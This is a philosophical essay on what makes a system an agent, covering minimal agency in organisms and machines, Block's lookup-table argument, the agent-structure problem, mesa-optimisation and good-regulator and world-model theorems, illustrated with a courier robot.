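These accounts mostly start with adult humans, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that this makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. Two papers from 2009 start with simple organisms instead. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require an agent to be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by its own norms. A bacterium's norms come from its metabolism. Swimming towards sugar is good for it because it needs food to survive. The courier robot fails the third condition even with the planner installed, because its existence does not depend on delivering parcels.

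Tyler Burge sets a weaker requirement for agency in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms*. He counts behaviour as primitive agency when it comes from the coordinated functioning of the whole organism, as when a single-celled paramecium swims by beating its cilia. Digestion does not count, because it is the work of a part. The organism does not need beliefs, intentions or even representations of its surroundings.

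Both accounts are about living things, so Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets them aside and turns to Fred Dretske, who holds that agency requires learning. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird tries some, finds them tasty and learns to peck when it is in that state. Dretske counts this pecking as an action because the bird learned it partly as a result of the connection between the state and the pellets. A thermostat fails this test because its designers built in the link between low temperature and heating.

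Butlin's objection is that an image classifier passes. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, may develop an internal pattern that is correlated with pictures of pandas, and it learns to respond to that pattern with the label "panda". But it doesn't seem to have a goal. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs because they contribute to success over a whole series of interactions. Reinforcement learning can produce this. A common method called Q-learning stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and after each action it adjusts the value in the direction of

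R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the courier robot learns in this way, with a reward of 1 for arriving, no other rewards and γ = 0.9. The final move comes to have a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The robot thus learns to make early moves because of what they make possible later. AlexNet's labels do not affect which image it receives next, and its training method would not pick up on this even if they did.

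Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, cover organisms and machines with a single list of seven capacities:

1. Representation of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours available to it.
2. Goal-directedness, which means having or acquiring goals or values and using internal resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation, which combines these two capacities to give each available behaviour an expected value.
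4. Decision-making, or selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring, so that the system can carry out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning from differences between what the system expected and what happened.
7. Autonomy, or exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

Each capacity comes in degrees, so a system has an "agential profile" rather than a single score. A sponge larva has a low agential profile because it has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a reef to anchor itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and turns itself on when the floor is dusty also has a low agential profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, and they contrast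 both with a grain of sand, which may follow a path similar to the larva's as the current carries it.

They say that people do not usually consider image classifiers or AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, to be agents, because these systems only predict and categorise. Butlin has a better explanation, which is that a classifier has not learned to produce labels for the sake of their effects. This would be true even if somebody connected the labels, which are outputs like any other, to a motor.

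### Keeping goals consistent

A system could have most of these capacities and still achieve very little because its goals interfere with each other. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that theories of inner organisation tend to overlook this problem. He distinguishes two views of what it means for a system to represent a goal. Instrumentalists think it means behaving in a certain kind of pattern, as in Dennett's intentional stance, while realists think the system must contain real internal representations that it uses in its calculations.

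Instrumentalism guarantees some coherence in agents, since an observer can attribute goals to a system only if its behaviour is consistent enough. Realism does not, because each representation inside a system could work properly while the system as a whole undermines its own goals. Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of his friends. If he holds back to impress them and then gorges himself, he undermines both goals, however cleverly he pursues each one. He needs a fairly stable way of weighing them against each other.

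The courier robot could have the same trouble if it had to deliver parcels and keep its battery charged. If it always planned a perfect route but switched goals every other move, it could go back and forth until the battery ran out. An engineer could prevent this by scoring both goals on a common scale, or by making the robot finish one task before starting another, much as intentions do in Bratman's account.

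Shea concludes that mechanisms for coherence are a further dimension of agency, and that they matter more as a system's other mechanisms become more sophisticated. The requirement cannot be very strict, because people are often incoherent and are still agents. Shea argues that realists should look for such mechanisms, but he deliberately leaves the notion of coherence loose, so his argument does not establish how much coherence is enough.

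### Habit and skill

Habits are awkward for any theory that requires a system to consider its options. A woman setting out for a friend's house on Saturday might drive towards her office out of habit. She steers, brakes and stops at lights, so she is guiding the car in Frankfurt's sense. But if someone asks why she is going to the office, she may well say she hadn't realised she was, in which case she isn't going there intentionally by Anscombe's test.

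Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* explains the difference in terms of control. In goal-directed control, a system represents the value of outcomes and which actions lead to them, and uses both to calculate the value of each action. In habitual control, it has learned only the values of the actions themselves. Psychologists can tell the two apart by making an outcome less attractive. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with nausea. When the rats were returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed it less. They had never learned that pressing was followed by anything bad, so they must have connected the lever with the pellets and the pellets with feeling ill. In later experiments, rats that had trained for much longer kept pressing.

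The two versions of the courier robot also differ on this test. If the owner decides that deliveries to room 14 are now worthless, the planner can stop making them as soon as someone changes that value. The Q-learner has only its stored values for moves, so it will keep going to room 14 until enough unrewarded trips have changed them. Dung accepts that habits express preferences but treats goal-directed control as a higher degree of agency. Butlin would count the Q-learner as an agent. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) argues more generally that some purposive actions involve no awareness of reasons and need a different kind of explanation from those that do.

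Skilled athletes are a harder case for the idea that agency requires deliberation. A tennis player returning a fast serve has no time to deliberate, and many players say that thinking about a stroke makes it worse. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus regarded such unreflective skill as the highest form of expertise, and on one reading the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* describes something similar in Butcher Ding, who no longer thinks about his cutting and does it effortlessly. If agency required comparing options afresh before each movement, the best players would be least like agents when they were playing best.

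None of the main theories has to accept this. Davidson required that a belief and a desire cause the movement, which they can do without deliberation. Bratman can say that the player settled on a strategy before the serve, and Frankfurt can point to the fine corrections she makes during the stroke. The rat experiments also suggest how her skill differs from a fixed reflex. If she learned just before the match that winning would disqualify her from a bigger tournament, she could start missing on purpose, whereas a network that had learned only to return serves would keep returning them. Her goals still control her skill, even though she does not think about them at every stroke.

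### Language models

Dung rates systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. He holds that a language model on its own lacks autonomy because it does nothing until prompted. In his view it also lacks efficacy, because it produces only text and relies on others to act on it. Both judgements change when a developer adds a scaffold, because the model and scaffold together are a different system from the model alone.

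Butlin's criterion depends instead on how a model was trained. A model trained only to predict the next piece of text is much like AlexNet, because its outputs during training do not change which text comes next. If developers then reward it for complete answers or finished tasks, its earlier words affect its later inputs, and training can favour words for what they make possible. By this standard, the reinforcement learning that developers now commonly add would make a model a minimal agent, with or without a scaffold.

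Whether a machine can act for reasons is more contentious. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that a reinforcement learning system does so if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead. Dung replies that this is just goal-directed control. He thinks acting for reasons, in the usual philosophical sense, involves having beliefs that can combine with different goals and change with new evidence, and probably also being able to reflect on one's reasons and reject the bad ones. Dung suggests examining a language model's internal representations as well as its verbal reasoning. This seems sensible, because a model could easily write text that looks like such reflection without the reflection affecting what it does.

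In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not agents in the sense that matters for moral responsibility, because they do not own their outputs as commitments or produce them for reasons. He adds that picking words at random according to their probabilities is not choosing. He is right about the randomness, since adding a coin toss to the courier's table would not make it an agent. He also points out that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise how these models operate. This does not help his case, because every system has such a mapping, presumably including a person, and theories of inner organisation are about how the system computes it. His other main premise, that a model's outputs have meaning only because people give it to them, seems to apply equally to the map in the courier's planner.

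### One kind or several capacities

The theories may conflict in these cases simply because there is no single property for them to be about. Philosophers use "natural kind" for a category that reflects how the world is divided up, independently of anyone's interests. Gold is the standard example, because all gold has the same atomic number and this explains most of its other properties. On the sceptical view, "agency" is instead a convenient label for a cluster of capacities, such as pursuing goals, planning, learning and acting without supervision, and a system can have some of them without the others.

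There is evidence that a system can have some of these properties without the others. A robot that chose its movements at random could be autonomous and efficacious without having goals. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, reasons and plans like anybody else but scores very low on Dung's efficacy dimension. The courier's planner represents and compares routes but doesn't learn, while the Q-learner learns but cannot plan.

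If agency is a cluster, it often makes no sense to ask which of two systems is more of an agent. Dung proposes that one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule cannot rank the planner against the Q-learner, or a chatbot against a sponge larva. Dung still treats some minimal goal-directedness as a yes-or-no requirement. The other four dimensions all presuppose it, so a system without it is not an agent at all. He defines this minimum as Dennett does, so his account of inner organisation rests on a behavioural test.

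Other writers explain the variety differently. Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, argues that intentional action takes so many forms because people need a concept for picking out which behaviour to evaluate first. *We are confused about agency*, an online essay, compares agency to biological life, which also takes many forms and uses many mechanisms but operates under common constraints. Its author does not expect a single elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. One commenter objected that anomalies in a theory usually mean that a better one can be found, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

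*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defends the opposite position and identifies one essential property of agents, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. This means that an agent can represent what would happen if it did one thing or another. This criterion classifies cases much more sharply. The courier's planner is an agent, but the Q-learner is not. The sponge larva probably isn't one either, and Burge's paramecium almost certainly isn't, which anyone who thinks that agency began with simple organisms will find unacceptable.

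This dispute is partly about how to use a word, since Dung already treats the same ability as a high degree of goal-directedness. It is also partly empirical, because a cluster can still be a natural kind if something reliably causes its properties to occur together. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that biological species are kinds of this sort. Chai and Railton likewise call their seven capacities a connected "functional kind", because together they allow a system to pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. In animals, evolution has tended to produce these capacities together, so somebody who sees a cat stalking a bird can reasonably assume that the cat also learns and acts without being told to. Engineers can add the capacities to software one at a time, so the fact that a program is called an agent is much weaker evidence about what else it can do, and anyone assessing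 it would have to check for each capacity separately.

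## The lookup table, compression and generality

If agency depends on inner organisation, two systems could behave identically in every situation even though only one is an agent. The best-known argument of this kind is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes a machine that holds an hour's conversation by looking up what to say. Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, but his machine raises the same problem for agency.

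### A machine that converses by retrieval

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved this test on his opponents' behalf, so that it no longer depended on how easily judges are fooled. On the improved version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be. He then argued as follows:

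1. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which at least one party's remarks make sense. In principle, a very large team could list them all, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.
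4. This machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, so it is intelligent according to the definition.
5. In fact it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The definition is therefore wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The argument also covers physical behaviour. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such series of a given length, so a list could pair each with a movement. A robot with this list could act as sensibly as a person in every situation without working anything out.

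Someone who accepts the behavioural definition could deny the fifth step. Block supports that step with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He does this by playing each grandmaster's moves against the other. People who learn this stop thinking of him as a genius, although his moves are as good as before.

The story suggests that the machine's intelligence belongs to the people who compiled the list. Block denies that this is true of every computer, arguing that a machine that can learn and solve problems has intelligence of its own. If his conversation machine makes a clever pun, though, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. He adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because its information processing is so elementary. This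 version of his argument is stronger because it depends on what the machine does, not on who made it.

A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, and that its internal processes don't matter. Such a reply must find a fault in behaviour that is sensible by definition. One possible fault is that a machine whose answers were recorded last year cannot discuss this morning's news, but Block answers that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

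Others object that the machine could not exist. Block supposes that 10^15 sentences of 20 words make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. There would then be 10^1500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Storing the conversations as a branching tree would save space because strings with the same opening could share one copy of it, but Block concedes that such methods only delay the point at which the machine becomes too large to build. He thinks this doesn't matter because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine that is merely conceivable is enough to refute that claim.

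Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system must also avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block points out that this is a condition on the system's internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted his conclusion. He seems right, but the amendment is still useful to engineers, who have to work with machines that can exist. If no one could build the table, a real system that behaves equally well must produce its behavior in some other way.

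### The size of the courier's table

The courier robot's table is small enough to calculate. If every door is always open, the table needs one row for each combination of 25 positions and 24 destinations, which makes 600 rows. Each row holds one of four moves, which takes 2 bits, so the whole table fits into 150 bytes. (This assumes that the rows are in a fixed order, so that the robot can calculate which row to read and the inputs themselves take up no space.)

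Each door that may be open or shut doubles the number of rows. With 10 such doors, the table needs 600 × 2^10 = 614,400 rows, or about 154 kilobytes at 2 bits per row. The building has 40 doorways, and if all of them can vary, the table needs 600 × 2^40, or about 6.6 × 10^14 rows, which take up about 165 terabytes.

The route planner's code is the same length in all three cases, because it receives the list of open doors as an input. If the code takes 2,000 bytes, the table is shorter with up to three variable doors and longer with four or more.

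Someone also has to fill in the table. A computer that worked out a million rows a second would take 21 years to fill it in. If the robot had to learn each row separately by trying moves, it would have to be in every situation at least once, which would take about 21 million years at one move per second.

### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure

In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that such an architecture could be defined as a world model, a goal and a search for an output that leads to the goal. A giant lookup table seems to be a counterexample, since it could behave like an agent without any of these. But Garrabrant pointed out that the architecture might lie in the table's causal history, because it may take an agent to find the right table.

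He suggested that whenever a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. The last possibility covers the case where a short program prints every possible table. The courier's table would be somewhere in the output, but someone would still have to pick it out.

In the courier's simplest table, where all the doors are open, 200 of the 600 rows have only one best move and the other 400 have two. A table filled in at random would be right in every row with probability 1/2^800, or about one in 10^241. Anyone who finds a correct table can therefore be sure that it came from something that reflects the layout of the building.

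That source might not compare routes, though. The courier's fixed rule of going along the row and then the column also gives the shortest route when no door is closed, so an engineer could use it to fill in the table. One could reply that the engineer is an agent. Garrabrant also wanted his definition to be broad enough to include evolution, which would account for the sphex wasp's routine at her burrow. But the broader the definition of architecture, the less we learn from the answer about the system we actually have to deal with. Garrabrant himself mostly doubted that any definitions would make the claim both true and useful.

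A table's causal history does explain whose goals its moves serve. If an engineer copies the table from a planner that was trying to reach the wrong room, the robot will go to the wrong room too, but it cannot work out a new way to get there. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, through which a person hears each question and thinks of a reply. The people who compile a table finish before the first question arrives, so it contains only responses to situations they covered in advance.

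Researchers now call the general question the agent-structure problem. *Agent structure problem* describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that systems with agent-like behaviour probably have agent-like structure. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) tries to turn the conjecture into a claim mathematicians could prove or disprove. His working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts: a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of the values used to choose between them.

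Altair proposes running every policy from a large class in every environment from another large class, and keeping the policies that reach a performance of at least p by time t. Giant lookup tables would pass this test, so he also removes any policy whose description is longer than a limit, ℓ. He expects the remaining policies to have more agent structure as t and p increase and ℓ decreases. The ideal result would be a formula for the least agent structure a remaining policy can have, given t, p and ℓ.

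The environments have to be varied, because otherwise a simple rule may do well. In a maze without loops, for example, keeping to the left-hand wall always leads to the exit. The limit ℓ also has to allow at least one real agent, or the test might exclude everything that performs well. Another way to exclude lookup tables is to keep adding environments, since any finite table will eventually lack a necessary row.

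Altair says this is not yet a conjecture, because he has not defined the main terms, including the degree of agent structure. He also allows that some policies might perform perfectly without any such structure. Commenters on John Wentworth's *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* have looked for physical examples. One suggested a virus that steers a whole population towards coughing without planning anything, but added that a planner might have had to build the virus. This is the same point Garrabrant makes about causal history.

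### Ruling out a table by its length

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood, who worked with Altair, makes one part of this precise by considering a sealed box that seems to compute some function. Testing alone can never show that the box doesn't contain a table, because a table can match any finite set of results. But a table needs an entry for each input tested, while a program that computes the function stays the same length. If the tester knows the length of the program in the box, enough correct answers will rule out a table.

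Suppose a table has m entries, counting inputs and outputs together, and that the ith distinct entry occurs n_i times. To make the table as short as possible, a programmer would give the most common entries the shortest codes. Harwood shows that the table then takes up at least

L_min = Σ n_i log₂(m / n_i) bits.

His example is a box with a million-bit program that adds a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the inputs and outputs are different, the formula reduces to m log₂ m, which reaches a million when m is about 63,000. The tester can therefore rule out a table after about 31,500 correct answers.

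For the courier's full table, the formula gives about 4.4 petabytes, 27 times the 165 terabytes calculated above, because Harwood assumes that a table stores its inputs. A table with its rows in a fixed order doesn't have to, so a cautious tester would count only the outputs. This would make no difference in the courier's case, where the planner is many billions of times smaller than either figure.

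Several commenters on Harwood's argument objected that retrieving an answer and computing it lie on a spectrum. A program might do a simple calculation on its input and then look up the result. An engineer could shrink the courier's table this way by first rotating or reflecting the floor plan, so that up to eight equivalent situations share a row. That would reduce the table to about 21 terabytes, and the robot would be partly computing its moves. One commenter went further and said that, for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way to compress its table.

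Harwood accepts that there are mixed cases. He replies that somebody can point to the row for each input in a table, even a compressed one, but not in a program that computes the answers directly. The two can also behave differently, because a table must give at least one wrong answer if there are more possible inputs than a program has room to store. This answers the objection well enough, since two things can be clearly different even if many cases fall between them.

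The same commenter said that knowing which algorithm a system is running is usually much more important than knowing that it isn't a lookup table. Harwood thought this was fair, and it is the main limitation of his result.

### Why training might favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a more specific claim about which algorithm training will find. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser,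 from the Greek for "below".

One of the reasons they give for expecting this is compression. Some tasks require a very complicated policy, but training methods tend to produce simple algorithms. A network can satisfy both constraints by storing a way of working out good actions instead of the actions themselves. The courier's planner does this, and could replace 165 terabytes of moves with 2 kilobytes of code.

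Another reason is variety, which Hubinger and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, illustrate with a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates left. Suppose training can supply P bits in total and has to prepare a system for N different kinds of environment. If it prepares for each one separately, each gets P/N bits. It could instead spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that supplies x bits in whatever environment the system finds itself in. Each environment then gets

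(P − f(x))/N + x.

If every bit of search takes 20 bits to build, so that f(x) = 20x, building it is worthwhile once there are more than 20 kinds of environment, and the advantage grows as the task becomes more varied.

The model assumes that the cost of building the search procedure doesn't depend on the environments. Critics doubted this, because efficient search usually relies on knowledge of the particular problem. A procedure that must handle more kinds of environment may need more of this knowledge, so its cost could rise with N. Search also helps in a new environment only if the system can identify its options, predict their results and judge how good those results would be. If the courier's map leaves out a wall, for example, the planner may choose a route that the wall blocks.

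The compression argument has a similar gap, because a short program is not necessarily easy to store in a neural network. A loop that runs 20 times takes no more code than one that runs twice. But a simple network passes its input through each layer once, so it would need a separate copy of the loop's contents for each repetition. The number of weights is fixed before training begins, so any preference for simple algorithms has to come from how training adjusts them, and training may not favour the programs a human programmer would consider short.

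The strongest alternative to search is a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, each of which works in a limited range of cases. One critic of the 2019 argument thought a large enough collection could play chess to almost any standard. Another reader replied with a game in which this seems impossible. The player starts with a random string. On each turn, they add A or B to the end and replace the result with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version designed to have no usable pattern. The player wins if the first bit of the string is 1 after 10 turns. Random play wins half the time, while a player who can test some of the 1,024 possible sequences of moves in advance will almost always find a winning one. The critic agreed about this game but maintained the claim for realistic tasks, which usually have patterns.

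*My naive take on risks from learned optimization* asks what experiment could show that the compression claim is false. This is a reasonable complaint about a largely theoretical argument. Researchers have since begun to look for search inside trained networks.

### Memory, computing time and new cases

A heuristic is also quick to use. Search needs less memory than a table but more computation each time the system acts. The courier's designs compare as follows when all 40 doorways can vary, again assuming that the planner takes 2,000 bytes.

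| Design | Memory | Work for each move | After adding a sixth row and column of rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 165 terabytes | Read one row | Needs 363 exabytes of moves |
| Fixed rule | Under 1 kilobyte | Check up to four doors | Works as before, but still gets stuck in dead ends |
| Route planner | 2 kilobytes | Check up to 25 rooms on the map | Needs the new dimensions, then checks up to 36 rooms |

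The planner's extra work is trivial here but would not be in chess, where the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move. A designer who needed answers in a millisecond might accept using more memory. Training that penalised slow answers would also push a network towards storing results instead of working them out.

Practical systems can combine a lookup table with a planner. If 50 patterns of open and closed doors accounted for nearly all of the robot's working day, an engineer could store the moves for those patterns in about 8 kilobytes and run the planner only for the rest. On most days, an observer would see only stored moves, because the planner would run only in unusual situations, which is when its goal would matter most.

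Some writers think language models are closer to the table than their abilities suggest. According to *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), whether a model succeeds at a task depends entirely on whether it has trained on "sufficiently similar" ones. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. The standard example is chess and "chmess", which is chess with slightly different rules. But a literal table contains only exact matches, so most of the theory depends on what counts as "sufficiently similar". If a courier had trained on a million door patterns and then handled every other pattern, one could say the new ones were similar enough, even if the courier was running a planner. The theory is therefore mainly about which cases a model can handle, not how it handles them.

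*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a post from March 2026, suggests that a model contains an enormous number of small circuits, each able to perform only a few steps in sequence, and that the model selects and combines them without any general search. Its main evidence is that models often seemed to try one strategy after another and less often used what went wrong to form a complicated new one. The hypothesis would explain how a system could be capable without having the structure of an agent.

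The post's author concedes that the picture is less clear when models reason at length in text, because each step can build on earlier ones. Commenters pressed this point, and one argued that human thought may also consist of crude mechanisms that together achieve impressive things. If a long enough sequence of shallow circuits can propose a plan, predict its results and reject it, the system as a whole is searching, even though no single circuit is. The depth of a single circuit is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do over thousands of steps.

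### Short programs without goals

The compression argument proves that a program much too small to store an answer for each situation it handles correctly isn't a lookup table and must be using some regularity in the task. Such a program can exist only if the task has some regularity, because most possible tables can't be compressed much. There are 2^1200 ways to fill in the courier's 600 rows but fewer than 2^1000 programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so almost none of those tables can be produced by a program that short. The courier's planner can be short because buildings have regularities it can use.

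A program can be short without being an agent. A five-line program that calculates square roots replaces an endless table, but it has no goal. A robot that followed the left-hand wall would reach every room in a building whose corridors form no loops, and it would need very little code and never compare routes. AlphaGo's policy network is far smaller than a table of Go positions would be, and it chooses strong moves without looking ahead.

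Demanding better performance can rule out some of these programs. The wall-following robot fails if it has to take the shortest route, and the fixed rule fails if there are dead ends. But to conclude that the remaining programs are agents, somebody would have to prove that every sufficiently short program that still does well represents options and evaluates them. Altair's project aims for such a result but has not reached one. Until somebody does, we can infer from a system's size and performance that it computes its answers, but not that it does so by comparing possible actions.

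## Whether competent systems come to contain world models and search

A system that handles far more situations than it could store answers for must compute at least some of its answers. Some researchers have tried to prove what such a system has to contain, and others have looked inside trained networks. The theorems give good reason to think that a sufficiently versatile system contains a model of its surroundings. They do not show that it has a goal of its own or that it compares plans. The evidence on those two questions comes from a small number of networks that play chess, push boxes or write rhymes.

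### The good regulator theorem

The oldest result is the "good regulator theorem" from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They concluded that anyone who builds a successful regulator has to build a model, whether they mean to or not, and that the brain must also model its environment.

In the theorem, S is the state of the system, such as the weather outside a house, and R is what the regulator does, such as how much heating it turns on. Together they determine the outcome Z = ψ(R, S), here the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), as low as possible. Entropy is low when the outcome is nearly always the same.

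Their proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in one state s the regulator sometimes does r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to z₂. Moving some probability from the rarer outcome to the commoner one always lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes from the same state.
2. It could still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but this makes it more complicated without making it any better. The simplest optimal regulator therefore does exactly one thing in each state, so that R = h(S) for some function h.

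In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that chooses its action by coin toss in one of those states gets outcome z₁ with probability 5/6 and z₃ with probability 1/6, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes the action that leads to z₁, the entropy falls to zero.

Conant and Ashby call h a model of the system because it maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. This is a very loose use of the word. Harwood points out that h can be constant, in which case the regulator does the same thing whatever happens. The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. The theorem counts a regulator as good if it keeps entropy low, even if the result is bad, such as a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at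 350°F. Conant and Ashby concede that a regulator that isn't a model in their sense can be just as successful, though it will be unnecessarily complex.

They prove that the best regulator doesn't need to choose its actions at random. By this standard, the courier's lookup table would count as a model of the building just because it gives one move for each situation.

### Repairing the theorem

John Wentworth calls the title and summary of the original good regulator paper possibly the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he first considers a regulator that receives only some evidence X about the state S and must maximise expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator responds the same way to any two pieces of evidence that give the same probabilities for S, so it behaves as if it had calculated P(S | X) and acted on that alone.

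*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) proves a matching result for entropy that allows random noise. Harwood stresses that such theorems describe a regulator's behaviour and do not show its internal structure. One commenter objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything, and that the theorem doesn't cover it. Harwood replied that the set-up is a toy model and that he was not trying to design better thermostats.

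Wentworth's second version does apply to what the system stores internally. Suppose the courier robot tours the building at night to see which doors are locked, but learns its destination only in the morning and can keep only a note, M, until then. If the possible destinations are varied enough, any two different sets of beliefs about the doors will require different routes for at least one destination, so the note has to distinguish them. If the robot must also store as little as possible, the note should leave out everything irrelevant, such as the colour of the doors. The robot should therefore write the same note on two nights exactly when what it saw gives the same probabilities for which doors are locked. This makes the note equivalent to P(S | X), the probabilities for which doors are locked (S) given what the robot saw (X).

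The argument applies only if the system's decisions are optimal, its information arrives in stages, it stores as little as possible, and the later information can present enough different problems. Trained networks are rarely optimal, and a network with spare capacity can store the colours too. The note also records only how things probably are, so the robot would still have to know where each move leads to plan a route.

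In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repair the theorem by giving the observer a larger role. The observer picks a "good set" of joint states of the system and its environment, such as all states in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The system counts as a good regulator if, starting from at least some joint states in this set, the system and environment never leave it. Virgo and colleagues prove that the observer can then always interpret the system's internal states as beliefs about the environment, and that these beliefs change consistently as new inputs arrive.

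This result needs almost no assumptions, so it applies to both thermostats and organisms. But the beliefs attributed to a system may be trivial, and another observer may attribute different ones. Virgo and colleagues connect the result to Dennett's intentional stance, and it is best read as support for the behavioural view of agency, since it gives no reason to expect that a robot contains a map.

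### Recovering a model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more informative theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They ask what one can learn about an environment from the choices of a system that can pursue many goals in it.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole current state. A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be put in sequence or joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine or find an engineer. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

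An agent is a deterministic policy π that takes a history and a goal and gives an action. The only requirement is a regret bound, which limits how much worse it does than the best possible policy. For every goal of depth up to n,

P(goal achieved under π) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability any policy could reach).

If δ = 0.1, for example, the agent is always at least 90% as likely to succeed as it could be. How the agent was built or trained doesn't matter, and it needn't satisfy any axioms of rational choice.

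Richens and colleagues prove that one can work out the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), from this policy alone. They offer the agent a choice between two goals and observe which it pursues. Suppose a door in the courier's building sticks, so that each push gets the robot through with probability 0.7. An experimenter who doesn't know this number tells the robot either to move north first and then get through the door at most k times in ten attempts, or to move south first and then get through more than k times in ten attempts.

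The robot can't affect how many attempts succeed, so the better choice depends only on the door. For k = 6, the chance of getting through at most k times is 35%, and an optimal robot goes south first. For k = 7, the chance is 62%, and the robot goes north first. The experimenter sees it switch at 7 and concludes that the door opens about seven times in ten. With 100 attempts, the switch would come at 70, which gives a finer estimate. A less reliable robot might pick the worse option when the two are close, making the switching point less exact.

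In general, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, because it includes the first move, ten visits to the door and ten results. For the sticking door, the bound gives these figures:

| Attempts | Depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
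| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

An agent that is only a tenth as likely to succeed as it could be still reveals the probability fairly accurately, if it does at least this well on very long goals. The bound is less useful for rare events. If the door jams only once in 1,000 attempts, the bound for δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts allows an error of 0.003, three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent and still have no useful estimate of how often something unusual happens.

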